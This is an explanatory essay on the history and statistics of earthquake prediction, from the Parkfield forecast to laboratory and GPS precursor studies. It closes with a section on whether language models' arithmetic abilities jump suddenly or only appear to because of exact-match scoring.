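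The multiplier 2.78 is large because there are only five intervals, and the term under the square root allows for error in the mean. The range runs from 1966 to about 2010, so the full record supported 1988 as a best guess but gave hardly any idea of how far off that guess might be.

Bakun and Lindh got a window of only 5.2 years either side of 1988 by leaving out the 1934 earthquake. They numbered all six earthquakes in order, fitted a straight line to the dates of the other five, and extended it to the seventh. The line was $T=21.7n+1836.2$, where $n$ is the earthquake's number and $T$ is its date. In the table, 1966.5 means the middle of 1966.

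| Number | Actual date | Date on the line | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1857.0 | 1857.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1881.1 | 1879.6 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 1901.2 | 1901.3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1922.2 | 1923.0 | −0.8 |
| 5 (left out) | 1934.4 | 1944.7 | −10.3 |
| 6 | 1966.5 | 1966.4 | +0.1 |
| 7 | 2004.7 | 1988.1 | +16.6 |

Without the 1934 earthquake, the dates scatter around the line by about 1.1 years, compared with 7.2 years for the intervals. The 95% margin for the seventh earthquake is then $3.18\times 1.1\times 1.48\approx 5.2$ years, where 3.18 is the multiplier for a line fitted to five points and 1.48 allows for extending the line beyond the data.

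Bakun and Lindh had a physical argument for leaving 1934 out. In their model, stress on the fault rises steadily until it reaches the fault's strength and the fault must break, though occasionally something sets it off early. A magnitude 5.0 earthquake had struck nearby 55 hours before the 1934 earthquake and might have triggered it, and the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 equaled two normal intervals. But a similar earthquake of magnitude 4.9 in 1975 had not triggered a Parkfield earthquake. The model also ruled out late earthquakes, though there were too few cases to know that none would ever be late.

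They acknowledged some of this in a note, calling the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited". Most people heard only the 95% figure, but in the same note they also gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993 using another method, and a 31% chance if Parkfield earthquakes strike at random.

Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, called the explanation of the 1934 earthquake ad hoc and put the probability of the predicted earthquake occurring between 1985 and 1993 at about 60%, give or take 20 points. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (Savage, 1993) added that the earthquake had not happened when the forecast appeared in 1985, so the forecast should have assigned its entire 5% chance of error to a late earthquake. On that basis, the prediction had already failed in October 1991.

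The list of six may have been incomplete, since a later search of historical sources found smaller earthquakes in 1877 and 1908 that seem to have been on the same fault. If they are included, the mean interval drops to 12.9 years and the sequence looks much less regular. Researchers who extrapolate from a handful of small AI models to a large one also have to decide which data points to include.

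### Waiting for the earthquake

The Geological Survey put in a million dollars for instruments and California matched it. Eight years later, according to Roeloffs and Langbein's *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, scientists were running 21 networks designed to detect changes before an earthquake, including seismometers, wells, magnetometers and radon detectors. A laser measured distances of 5 to 8 km to within about a millimetre, several times a week. Strainmeters sealed in boreholes could detect rock being squeezed or stretched by one part in a billion over a few hours.

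Researchers had some reason to expect a signal. Twelve days before the 1966 earthquake, visiting Japanese seismologists had noticed fresh cracks along the fault, and nine hours before it, an irrigation pipe crossing the fault had broken. Slow slip on the fault could explain both, but nobody had been measuring it.

Unlike the officials at Haicheng and L'Aquila, the Parkfield team decided in advance what would trigger an alarm. It set thresholds for six of the networks and defined five levels of alert. At the highest level, it would tell California's emergency office that there was a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. A single tremor of magnitude 4.5 or more near where the 1966 earthquake began would trigger this alert.

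In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 tremor met that condition. The public warning went out, and no large earthquake followed. If one comes every 21.8 years on average, the chance in any given 72 hours is about 0.04%, so the warning's 37% was nearly 1,000 times the usual chance. One false alarm is weak evidence about whether 37% was right, because even if it was, no large earthquake should follow 63% of such warnings. But the method depended on the next earthquake having a foreshock, as those of 1934 and 1966 had.

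The prediction window closed at the end of that year. By then, two earthquakes of about magnitude 7 had struck near large Californian cities with far fewer instruments, and some scientists questioned whether Parkfield deserved so many. Savage pointed out that the reasoning behind the state's official forecasts would have given the fault segment in the southern Santa Cruz Mountains, which broke in October 1989, only a 5% chance of breaking before mid-1993.

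By October 1993, estimates of the chance of a Parkfield earthquake before 1995 ranged from 9 to 30%, depending on which past earthquakes forecasters included and how regular they assumed the intervals to be. One group found that when the time since the last earthquake was also used as evidence, the probability for the next year fell as that time grew, because a long wait suggests that the intervals vary more than people thought. Yet strain was still building up on the fault, which ought to have brought the earthquake closer.

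### September 2004

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, nearly 12 years after the deadline. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, called it the best recorded earthquake in the world to date and reported that no instrument had detected anything statistically significant beforehand.

The strainmeters were sensitive enough that the scientists could have missed only a very small precursor. Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field*, found no accelerating strain in the weeks, hours or seconds before the earthquake. A few sites showed minor changes during the last day, but these were neither significant nor of the expected form. Any slip at the starting point was smaller than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake and came from a patch less than 30 m across.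 Other experiments also failed to find the signal that had started the optimism of the 1970s, a change in wave speeds before the earthquake, although they found clear changes during and after it.

There was no foreshock either, not even a very small one. The rupture began at the southeastern end and ran northwest, the opposite direction to the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966.

Models based on strain did no better with the timing. If a fault always breaks at the same level of stress, the next earthquake should come once the fault has built up as much strain as the last one released. Surveys suggested that Parkfield had reached this point by about 1986. If a fault instead always drops to the same low level of stress, an earthquake after 38 years should have been larger than magnitude 6.

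The 2004 earthquake broke the expected section of fault and was about the expected size, but the timing "clearly failed", according to the California Integrated Seismic Network's *Comparison with the forecast*. Using seven earthquakes, the network estimated the typical variation in the interval between them at 0.44 of the mean, compared with the 0.2 assumed in the 1980s, and by the newer estimate the 2004 earthquake wasn't late.

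Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, gave the prediction less credit. They argued that an earthquake fitting the general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance, and that the 1985 statement was too vague in several respects to count as a prediction. They also complained that seismologists had defended the idea of characteristic earthquakes by adding adjustable parameters, which made it harder to refute. The match in place and size still has some value, but seismologists could have expected both from the fault's history without believing that its earthquakes came at regular intervals.

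Two similar experiments missed their target dates. The last great earthquake in Japan's Tokai region was in 1854, and the average interval was thought to be 117 years, which pointed to 1971. A 1978 law set up a prediction programme there, but the earthquake had still not come when ICEF reported in 2011. In Turkey's Mudurnu Valley, German and Turkish scientists expected an earthquake of about magnitude 6 some 15 to 21 years after the 1967 earthquake. Instead, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake broke the fault west of the valley in 1999.

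### Radon, magnetism and water

Elsewhere, researchers were collecting reports of every kind of precursor. By 1994, a panel of IASPEI, the international association of seismologists, had rejected 31 of 40 proposed precursors. It provisionally listed five, of which three were patterns in small earthquakes and two were changes in groundwater that had each been seen only once. The panel's chair wrote in 1997 that it wasn't clear anyone understood any of the five well enough to use it for prediction.

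Interest in radon had begun after its level in well water rose strongly near Tashkent, in Soviet Uzbekistan, before an earthquake in 1966. But half of any amount of radon decays within 3.8 days, so the gas can't travel far from its source. Anomalies hundreds of kilometres from an earthquake are therefore hard to explain, especially as distant instruments sometimes recorded one when closer instruments did not. Records spanning decades in Iceland and along the San Andreas fault don't support radon as a diagnostic precursor.

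The most convincing magnetic signal came before the 1989 earthquake in the Santa Cruz Mountains. Later analyses attributed it to the sun's effect on the Earth's magnetic field or to a faulty sensor. Parkfield had an instrument of the same type.

### The VAN dispute

The longest argument has been over earthquake predictions in Greece. The VAN team, named after the initials of Panayotis Varotsos, K. Alexopoulos and K. Nomicos, measured weak electric currents between pairs of electrodes in the ground. From the early 1980s, the team said it could use these currents to predict earthquakes above magnitude 5 from several hours to a few weeks ahead, with the location accurate to within 100 km and the magnitude to within 0.7 units.

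Kazuo Hamada evaluated VAN favourably in 1993. He found that it had predicted six of the 12 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, and that half of its predictions were correct. He estimated the probability gain at about four and rejected chance as the explanation with 99.8% confidence.

Max Wyss, a seismologist, checked another of the team's claims, that signals at one station perfectly matched earthquakes seven hours later. The team said its list of earthquakes came from the national observatory's bulletin, but Wyss found that the list left out 37% of the bulletin's earthquakes, including the largest, and that 40% of the earthquakes on the list weren't in the bulletin. Other critics complained that the team kept changing the rules for what counted as a success. Another group traced one of the signals to digital radio transmissions from a military base.

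VAN's defenders replied that Wyss had misunderstood their work and that the suggested calculation could give probabilities above one. They also said their criteria could separate real signals from radio noise. Critics had objected that such weak currents would fade long before reaching a station, and the defenders answered that faults conduct electricity better than the surrounding rock.

In February 2008, the VAN team posted a report online two weeks before a magnitude 6.9 earthquake, the strongest in Greece for decades. But Gerassimos Papadopoulos, who later served on ICEF, found VAN's reports too ambiguous to count as successes. ICEF concluded in 2011 that later testing had not confirmed the team's claims. The team has since published new statistical tests that support its claims, while a 2020 review found too many false alarms for practical use. Most seismologists remain unconvinced.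 Outsiders could settle much of this dispute by setting the rules and scoring every alarm themselves, as the organisers of the Californian contest did.

### Is prediction impossible?

In 1997, Robert Geller of the University of Tokyo, with Jackson, Kagan and Francesco Mulargia, argued in *Science* that earthquakes cannot be predicted. They described the Earth's crust as always close to breaking, so any small earthquake might grow into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of stress and strength across a large volume of rock, which nobody can measure. If they are right, more instruments won't produce a reliable alarm for an individual earthquake. Probability forecasts like those from the ETAS model would still work, because they don't require knowing which small earthquake will grow.

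Several observations fit this picture. For example, very small changes in stress can set off earthquakes. But ICEF pointed out that the picture can't hold strictly for a real fault system, because a real system is finite. The largest earthquakes relieve stress across the whole system, and a quieter period should follow while stress builds up again. Some predictability might therefore remain, at least over long periods. ICEF was not optimistic about finding diagnostic precursors soon, though it thought physical signals might still improve probability forecasts.

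Scientists have continued to look for precursors to the 2004 Parkfield earthquake. *Possible deep fault slip preceding the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2009) reports that faint tremor deep under the fault increased in the three months before the earthquake, perhaps because the fault was creeping faster about 16 km below where the earthquake started. The slip would have been too small for instruments at the surface to detect. In *Seismic attenuation and stress on the San Andreas Fault at Parkfield*, Malagnini, Nadeau and Parsons (2024) used data from 2001 to 2023 to examine whether seismic waves near the fault lost energy at a different rate as the earthquake approached. Both studies were retrospective and had only one large Parkfield earthquake to work with, so the next one will be the first real test of these possible precursors.

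The largest recent collection of evidence for earthquake precursors is a dataset of changes in underground water and gas, published in 2026. It contains more than 900 anomalies linked to over 500 earthquakes, taken from about 160 papers covering 28 countries. It is meant to show which measurements and geological settings are most promising. Most of the anomalies were within 100 km of the earthquake, but some were as far as 1,800 km away. About 70% come from India, China, Taiwan and Japan.

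Like the older radon compilation, the dataset is a list of successes. Most of the earthquakes in it were between magnitudes 4 and 6, which are common enough to produce many matches by chance. Suppose a region has one such earthquake every two months on average, and researchers count an anomaly as a success if one follows within two months. Then 63% of anomalies will count as successes even if they have nothing to do with earthquakes. A fairer test would apply one definition of an anomaly to the full records of the more than 300 series of measurements that the anomalies came from, and count the false alarms as well.

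## Slip before rupture: from laboratory samples to great earthquakes

The instruments at Parkfield could detect even a small slip on the fault before the 2004 earthquake, but they recorded none. Seismologists had good reason to expect slip, because laboratory faults consistently slip faster and faster before they fail. This acceleration gives warning of failure in samples small enough for a workbench, but it may not do so on faults hundreds of kilometres long. Researchers who study small AI models to learn about large ones have to make a similar extrapolation.

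### Listening to a laboratory fault

In one common experiment, researchers squeeze a block between two layers of glass beads, which stand in for the crushed rock inside a natural fault, and push the block forward. Stress builds until the layers give way and the block lurches forward, an event researchers call a *labquake*. The stress then drops and the cycle repeats, hundreds of times in a single experiment. Small slips inside the layers give off bursts of sound. According to *Predicting laboratory earthquakes with machine learning* (2020), these bursts begin once the friction has stopped rising and become more frequent as failure approaches.

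Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, tried to estimate the time until the fault's next failure from its sound alone. They divided the recording into short windows and calculated about 100 statistics for each, such as the mean and variance. They trained a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, to make the estimate from one window at a time. The model had no information about when the last labquake had happened.

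They scored it on labquakes left out of the training, using

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\hat t_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2},$$

where $t_i$ is the true time remaining, $\hat t_i$ the estimate and $\bar t$ the average. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. The random forest scored 0.89, while a forecast based only on the regular spacing of the labquakes scored 0.3. For cycles of similar length, 0.89 means a typical error of about a tenth of a cycle.

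The forecasts were accurate throughout the cycle, even long before the bursts began. The most useful statistic then was the variance of a faint sound that researchers had previously taken for noise. The sound probably comes from grains rubbing together as the block creeps, and its energy rises steadily until the fault fails. The method also worked at loads that were not in the training data. It worked when one cycle was unusually short, too, whereas the Parkfield prediction depended on regular intervals.

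*Estimating the Physical State of a Laboratory Slow Slipping Fault* (2018) applied the same approach to faults that fail by slipping slowly. It used the sound to estimate when the next slip would start and how long it would last, so the sound may also carry some information about the slip's size.

Solid rock also shows warning signs before it first breaks. King and Vinciguerra (2025), in *Generalised Time-Series Analysis of Fault Mechanics Using Explainable AI*, crushed four small cylinders of granite at different pressures. They trained a neural network on three of the tests to predict the fourth, and repeated this for each cylinder. The network predicted the timing of peak stress accurately at the two lower pressures but was off by up to 10% at the two higher ones. Four cylinders is a very small sample. The researchers also smoothed the data over a window defined as a share of each cylinder's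 final strength, which can't be known until the cylinder breaks.

### What changes with size

The block in the glass-bead experiment moved at 5 thousandths of a millimetre per second, or about 160 m a year. Natural faults move a few centimetres a year, and at very different temperatures. They are also rougher, often contain fluids, and lie kilometres from the nearest sensor. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues acknowledged most of this but pointed out that small laboratory slips have nearly the same ratio of small to large events as natural earthquakes. They took this as a sign that some of the physics also applies to natural faults.

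Size can matter even if the material and conditions stay the same. About 500 years ago, Leonardo da Vinci hung a basket from an iron wire and filled it with sand until the wire broke. He then repeated the test with shorter and shorter pieces, and concluded that a shorter wire can carry more. Sarkar, Biswas and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics*, explain this by the weakest flaw. A wire's stiffness is an average over all its material, but it breaks at its worst point, and a longer wire is likely to have a worse one. If each piece of wire has a probability $p$ of breaking under some load, the probability that a wire made of $n$ such pieces breaks is

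$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $n=100$, this is 63%. Somebody who tested a few short pieces would probably conclude that the long wire was safe.

The same review covers the *fibre bundle*, a simple model that shows where warning signs can come from. A load hangs from many parallel fibres of different strengths, and when one breaks, the others share its load, so more may break. Suppose the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma$ be the total load divided by the original number of fibres. If a fraction $U$ of the fibres survives, each carries $\sigma/U$, and all the fibres weaker than that have broken. So $1-U=\sigma/U$, which gives

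$$U=\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\sigma}}{2}.$$

There is no solution for $\sigma$ above 1/4, so the whole bundle fails at that load, although half its fibres were intact just before. The number of fibres that break when the load increases slightly is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-4\sigma}$. At 96% of the failure load, this number is five times its starting value and still rising, so anyone counting the breakages would see the failure coming.

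A rock sample in a press approaches failure in much the same way. The Earth's crust may be different, because it has been breaking for millions of years and may always be close to its limit. Physicists call this *self-organised criticality* and often illustrate it with a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. The sides steepen until they are barely stable. After that, any new grain may move a few others or start a slide down the whole pile. Geller's argument that earthquakes can't be predicted rests on this idea. The warning in the fibre bundle comes from its approach to the critical point, so a crust that is always near that point may give no such warning.

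### How a large earthquake starts

Seismologists have two main explanations of how large earthquakes begin. In the *nucleation* account, a patch of the fault starts to slip slowly, and the slip speeds up until the patch breaks and the rupture races along the fault. Laboratory work and theory suggest that the speed of the slip, $V$, rises in inverse proportion to the time left:

$$V(t)=\frac{A}{t_f-t}.$$

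Here $t_f$ is the time of failure and $A$ is a constant. The slip is 24 times as fast an hour before failure as it was a day before. Anyone who could measure the slip speed could predict the time of the earthquake by plotting $1/V$, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at $t_f$.

The formula has no term for the earthquake's size. Predicting size as well would require large earthquakes to start from larger patches, or with more slip, than small ones. Some laboratory experiments suggest that early slip increases with magnitude. But in the models ICEF describes, the patch has a characteristic size, so a small earthquake and a great one could start in the same way.

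In the *cascade* account, a large earthquake starts as a small one and keeps spreading. A small rupture adds stress to the neighbouring part of the fault, which may also break and add stress to the next part. How far the rupture spreads depends on the stress and strength of the rock ahead of it, and nothing at the starting point distinguishes a large earthquake from a small one beforehand. The ETAS model describes a similar process between separate earthquakes.

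The Gutenberg-Richter relation fits the cascade account well. In full, it is

$$\log_{10}N=a-bM,$$

where $N$ is the number of earthquakes above magnitude $M$, $a$ reflects how active the region is, and $b$ is usually close to 1. In densely monitored regions the relation holds down to below magnitude 0. It must fail at the top of the scale, because no earthquake can be larger than the fault system it occurs in. Between those limits there is no typical size at which ruptures stop. A rupture that has reached magnitude 2 has about a one in ten chance of reaching 3, and one that has reached 5 has about the same chance of reaching 6.

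A precursor could therefore be perfectly reliable and still be almost useless. Imagine an instrument that detects slow slip before every earthquake of magnitude 2 or more and never gives a false signal. Only about one signal in 10,000 would come before an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more. The instrument would give the place and time correctly, but people need to know about the magnitude 6, and the signal before it would look like all the others. (The Gutenberg-Richter relation doesn't prove the cascade account, since slip patches of many different sizes could produce the same statistics.)

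Measurements at L'Aquila limit how large any slip before the earthquake could have been. Two laser strainmeters about 20 km from the epicentre recorded no precursor. Seismologists measure the size of a slip by its *moment*, which is the area that slipped times the distance it slipped times the stiffness of the rock. ICEF reports that any slip near the starting point before the earthquake had less than 5 parts in 10 million of the main earthquake's moment. Magnitude rises by two-thirds of a unit for every tenfold increase in moment, so the limit corresponds to a magnitude of

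$$6.3+\tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10}(5\times10^{-7})\approx 2.1.$$

The limit at Parkfield was nearly the same, magnitude 2.2. Both limits allow for a small nucleation patch but rule out a slip zone comparable in scale to the coming earthquake.

### Three thousand GPS records

If slow slip before an earthquake is too faint for the instruments near one fault to detect, it might still show up in the average of many earthquakes. The slip's final acceleration lasts about a microsecond in typical experiments and computer models, but it could last much longer on an uneven natural fault. French geophysicists Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet searched GPS data for this slip and published the result in *Science* in 2023. They responded to their critics in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (2024).

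They used 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. The stations were within 500 km of the epicentre, and each recorded its position every five minutes. For each station, the researchers calculated how it would move if the fault slipped at the place and in the direction of the coming earthquake. They then compared the calculated and actual movements and added up the results:

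$$S(t)=\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\vec u_{ij}(t)\cdot\vec g_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $\vec u_{ij}(t)$ is the measured movement of station $j$ at time $t$ before earthquake $i$, and $\vec g_{ij}$ is the calculated movement. Their product is positive if the station moved in the expected direction. Dividing by $\sigma_{ij}^2$, the square of the station's noise level, gives noisier stations less weight. Random errors should mostly cancel in the sum, while slip before the earthquakes should add up.

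The sum fluctuated without a pattern for 46 hours, then rose in the last two. When the researchers smoothed the curve, its final value was 1.82 times the highest point of the preceding 46 hours. They repeated the calculation for 100,000 randomly chosen periods. Only 0.03% ended with a rise as high and as long as the real one.

The average slip implied by the signal was equivalent to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake, or about 9% of the moment of a magnitude 7. If the L'Aquila earthquake had begun with the same proportion, the early slip would have been equivalent to a magnitude 5.6, and the strainmeters could hardly have missed it. So if the slip is real, it can't both precede every earthquake and grow in proportion to its size. This doesn't refute the GPS result, because Bletery and Nocquet can't tell whether the signal comes from all the earthquakes or only some, or whether it grows with magnitude.

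Even if the signal is real, nobody could use it to issue a warning today, because the calculation requires knowing the earthquake's time, place and direction. Bletery said in Scientific American's *Subtle Movements That Precede Earthquakes Raise Questions about Predicting Disaster* that detecting the slip on a single fault would take sensors at least 100 times as sensitive as today's. In the same article, the seismologist Lucy Jones doubted that even such sensors would be enough. She compared the signal to foreshocks, which also seem to build up towards a large earthquake when researchers line up many sequences by the time of the mainshock. Yet foreshocks haven't given seismologists a way to predict earthquakes.

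### Signal or shared noise

Two other geologists, Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, soon reanalysed the data, which Bletery and Nocquet had made public. GPS stations in the same network share some errors, such as those caused by small mistakes in the satellites' calculated orbits. A shared error can make a whole network appear to move together, and adding more stations from that network doesn't cancel it. Owen (2023) reports in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* that the two-hour signal disappeared when Bradley and Hubbard subtracted the noise common to each network, which led them to conclude that the signal was noise.

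Bletery and Nocquet repeated this test and confirmed the result. For 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, they averaged the records from more than 200 km away and subtracted that average from every station. This removed the signal, and a similar signal appeared when they used only the subtracted average.

They then tested whether the filter might remove real slip as well. They took the records from 48 to 24 hours before each earthquake as realistic noise, added an artificial slip signal and applied the filter. The artificial signal vanished too, and again appeared in the part that the filter had removed. So the original signal's disappearance doesn't prove that it was noise. But they report that with noise from other periods, the filter usually made the artificial signal easier to see.

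The figure of 0.03%, which is how often noise from random times looks like the signal, also needs some care. The researchers measured the resemblance with a smoothing window of 1 hour 50 minutes, which is about as long as the signal itself and which they describe as an arbitrary choice. In another test, they kept the real records from before the earthquakes and shuffled the calculated movements among the stations. Real slip should match the correct arrangement much better than a shuffled one, while a shared error should match both about equally well. In 6.5% of the shuffles, the final rise was at least as high as with the correct arrangement, or 8% without the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. In a typical shuffle, the last value was still 1.23 times the earlier maximum, so shared noise probably accounts for a good part of the signal.

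Other tests suggest that the signal came from real slip. It was strongest when the researchers assumed the correct locations for the earthquakes, and it faded if they changed the assumed direction of slip by more than 30 degrees. However, three of the 90 earthquakes (Tohoku and two in California and Mexico) have 39% of the weight, and the signal is much weaker without them. Bletery and Nocquet have also withdrawn an earlier claim that a repeating signal before the Tohoku earthquake was a precursor.

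They later added newer earthquakes, for a total of 109. The final rise grew from 1.82 to 2.1 times the earlier maximum, although the curve now dipped in the last few minutes. This is encouraging, but the total still includes the 90 earthquakes in which they first found the signal. The slip remains possible but unproven until the method passes a prospective test.

### The GFZ study of earthquake families

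Researchers at GFZ, the German national research centre for geosciences, have instead looked for a precursor in the pattern of small earthquakes. They developed their method on laboratory faults (Karimpouli, Kwiatek and colleagues, 2024, *Empowering machine learning forecasting of labquake using event-based features and clustering characteristics*). They then applied it to five large natural earthquakes (Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues, 2026, *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization of earthquake catalog*, in *Nature Communications*).

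The method first groups small earthquakes into families. It measures how closely each earthquake is linked to an earlier one by

$$\eta_{ij}=t_{ij}\,r_{ij}^{\,d}\,10^{-bM_i},$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the time between them, $r_{ij}$ is the distance, $M_i$ is the magnitude of the earlier earthquake and $d$ describes how the epicentres are spread over the map. A small $\eta$ means a close link, and larger earthquakes can have links over longer times and distances. The researchers calculated about 100 features of each family, such as how tightly it clustered and how much strain it released. A standard algorithm, *k-means*, then sorted the families into categories by similarity, without any information about when the large earthquake came. The researchers themselves judged which category was the most "critical", meaning closest to failure.

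They also ran a version that moved forward through the records, fitting the categories to the early years and then checking whether each new family needed its own category.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Critical pattern, using all the data | New pattern, stepping forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, 2023 | 7.8 | About 8 months before | From mid-2022, over 6 months before |
| L'Aquila, Italy, 2009 | 6.1 | About 3 months before | About 1 month before |
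| Iquique, Chile, 2014 | 8.1 | About 2 weeks before | About 2 weeks before |
| Amatrice, Italy, 2016 | 6.2 | None | None |
| Noto, Japan, 2024 | 7.5 | None before the main earthquake | None |

(The study uses a slightly lower magnitude for L'Aquila than ICEF does.)

At L'Aquila, the warning time fell from three months to one when the researchers couldn't use later data. GFZ's *Hidden seismicity patterns before large earthquakes uncovered* calls this step-by-step test prospective, but all five earthquakes had already happened when the team designed the method. The team chose Kahramanmaraş, L'Aquila and Iquique because earlier studies had found unusual activity before them. It also tried five sorting algorithms on the Kahramanmaraş data, and only two gave categories that matched the known history. These choices could make the method look better than it would be on a new earthquake.

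The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but it contains some hints about one. Small families in the most critical category also appeared near Kahramanmaraş in 2018 and L'Aquila in 2006 and 2007, long before the large earthquakes. At Noto, the most critical families were aftershocks of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023. Activity then changed to a less critical type, which continued until the magnitude 7.5 earthquake. Estimating a false-alarm rate would require data from many more faults and quiet years. Sadegh Karimpouli, who led the work, said it does not make deterministic prediction possible but can show when a fault system is behaving differently than usual.

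The patterns also gave little indication of how large the earthquake would be. The Iquique earthquake was the largest of the five but had the shortest warning of the three that had any. The L'Aquila earthquake had a longer warning and released about a thousandth as much energy.

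## Arithmetic in language models: sudden jumps and smooth metrics

Even after testing AI models, researchers can disagree about whether a capability jumped, because the result may depend on how they score the answers. Much of this debate has been about arithmetic. Arithmetic problems have exactly one right answer, anyone can generate thousands of them, and they were among the first tasks on which large models seemed to improve suddenly.

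### A jump at 13 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They took many of their examples from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. One test covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved problems followed by a new one for the model to answer.

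GPT-3 came in eight sizes. The versions with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored close to zero on arithmetic. The next one, with 13 billion, scored far higher, although its training used only about twice the computing power. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters. On sums of four- and five-digit numbers, GPT-3 improved only at its largest size, 175 billion parameters.

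Wei and colleagues likened this to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. They concluded that nobody could have predicted the jump by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Knowing where one family of models had jumped didn't help much in predicting where another would. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Better training data may explain PaLM's advantage.

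Wei and colleagues also checked whether the scoring method caused the jumps. On six tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer, which can fall while the model's actual answers are still wrong. The loss fell even among small models that scored no better than chance, so these models were improving in a way the scores didn't capture. But Wei and colleagues found nothing in the loss that predicted the model size at which scores would jump. On three tasks they also tried metrics that give partial credit, and the jump remained.

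### Partial credit

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring was the main cause of the sudden jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability $p$. An exact-match metric gives credit only if all five digits are right, so the expected score is $p^5$. A smooth metric might instead count the wrong digits, which average $5(1-p)$.

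| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.03% |
| 0.35 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 3% |
| 0.65 | 1.75 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

Each row adds 0.15 to $p$, and the number of wrong digits falls by the same amount each time. But the exact-match score rises by only 3 percentage points over the first two steps and by 66 over the last two. Anyone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the model had suddenly learned to add.

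Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to model size by assuming that the loss on each digit follows a power law, like the loss on ordinary text. For a model with $N$ parameters and an answer of $k$ digits,

$$p(N)=e^{-(c/N)^{\alpha}},\qquad \text{accuracy}(N)\approx p(N)^{k},$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants for the task. The more digits an answer has, the more sudden the rise looks. They acknowledged that the digits aren't really independent. A model that fails to carry a one, for example, may get several digits wrong together. If the errors always came together, so that answers were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the exact-match score would simply equal $p$ and rise steadily.

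Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, and the researchers scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger. Performance improved steadily with size when measured by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer.

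Short tests make the jump look sharper still. A model with $p=0.3$ gets a five-digit answer completely right about once in 400 attempts, so on a test of 100 problems it will score zero nearly four times out of five. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, every model scored above chance even under exact match. (Asking for many answers to the same problem can reveal small probabilities too.)

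They also looked at the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice metric that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench tests use those two metrics. If 92% of all tests did, the figure would be no evidence that the metrics cause the jumps. Some of the jumps could also be due to chance, because there are tens of thousands of possible combinations of task, metric and model family.

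Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. A family of small image-recognition networks got steadily better at identifying single handwritten digits. When they gave credit only for getting a whole set of images right, the same networks' performance appeared to jump. This shows that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that every reported jump arose that way.

Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for this work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. In the paper, he and his two colleagues were more cautious, writing that the jumps reported so far were probably a mirage but that large models might still have emergent abilities.

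### What partial credit leaves unexplained

The smooth curves for arithmetic have only four points each. They omit the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues had seen the jump, and the largest of the four models is 26 times the size of the next largest. A sharp rise in performance within that gap would still appear on the graph as a straight line between two points.

Smooth progress can also be very fast. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for ordinary text, making a model ten times larger cuts the loss by about 16%. If the loss on each digit fell that slowly, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 would take a model about three million times larger. But GPT-3 became much better at three-digit sums when its size doubled. The loss on the digits must therefore have fallen far faster than the loss on ordinary text, and the metric can explain only part of the jump. For a company worried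 about having too little time to prepare, the speed of progress matters more than its smoothness.

A forecaster also needs to choose the right metric before the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues studied tasks where others had already reported jumps, and with dozens of metrics available, a smooth one is much easier to find afterwards. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that their paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In that sense, Li said, the abilities are still unpredictable.

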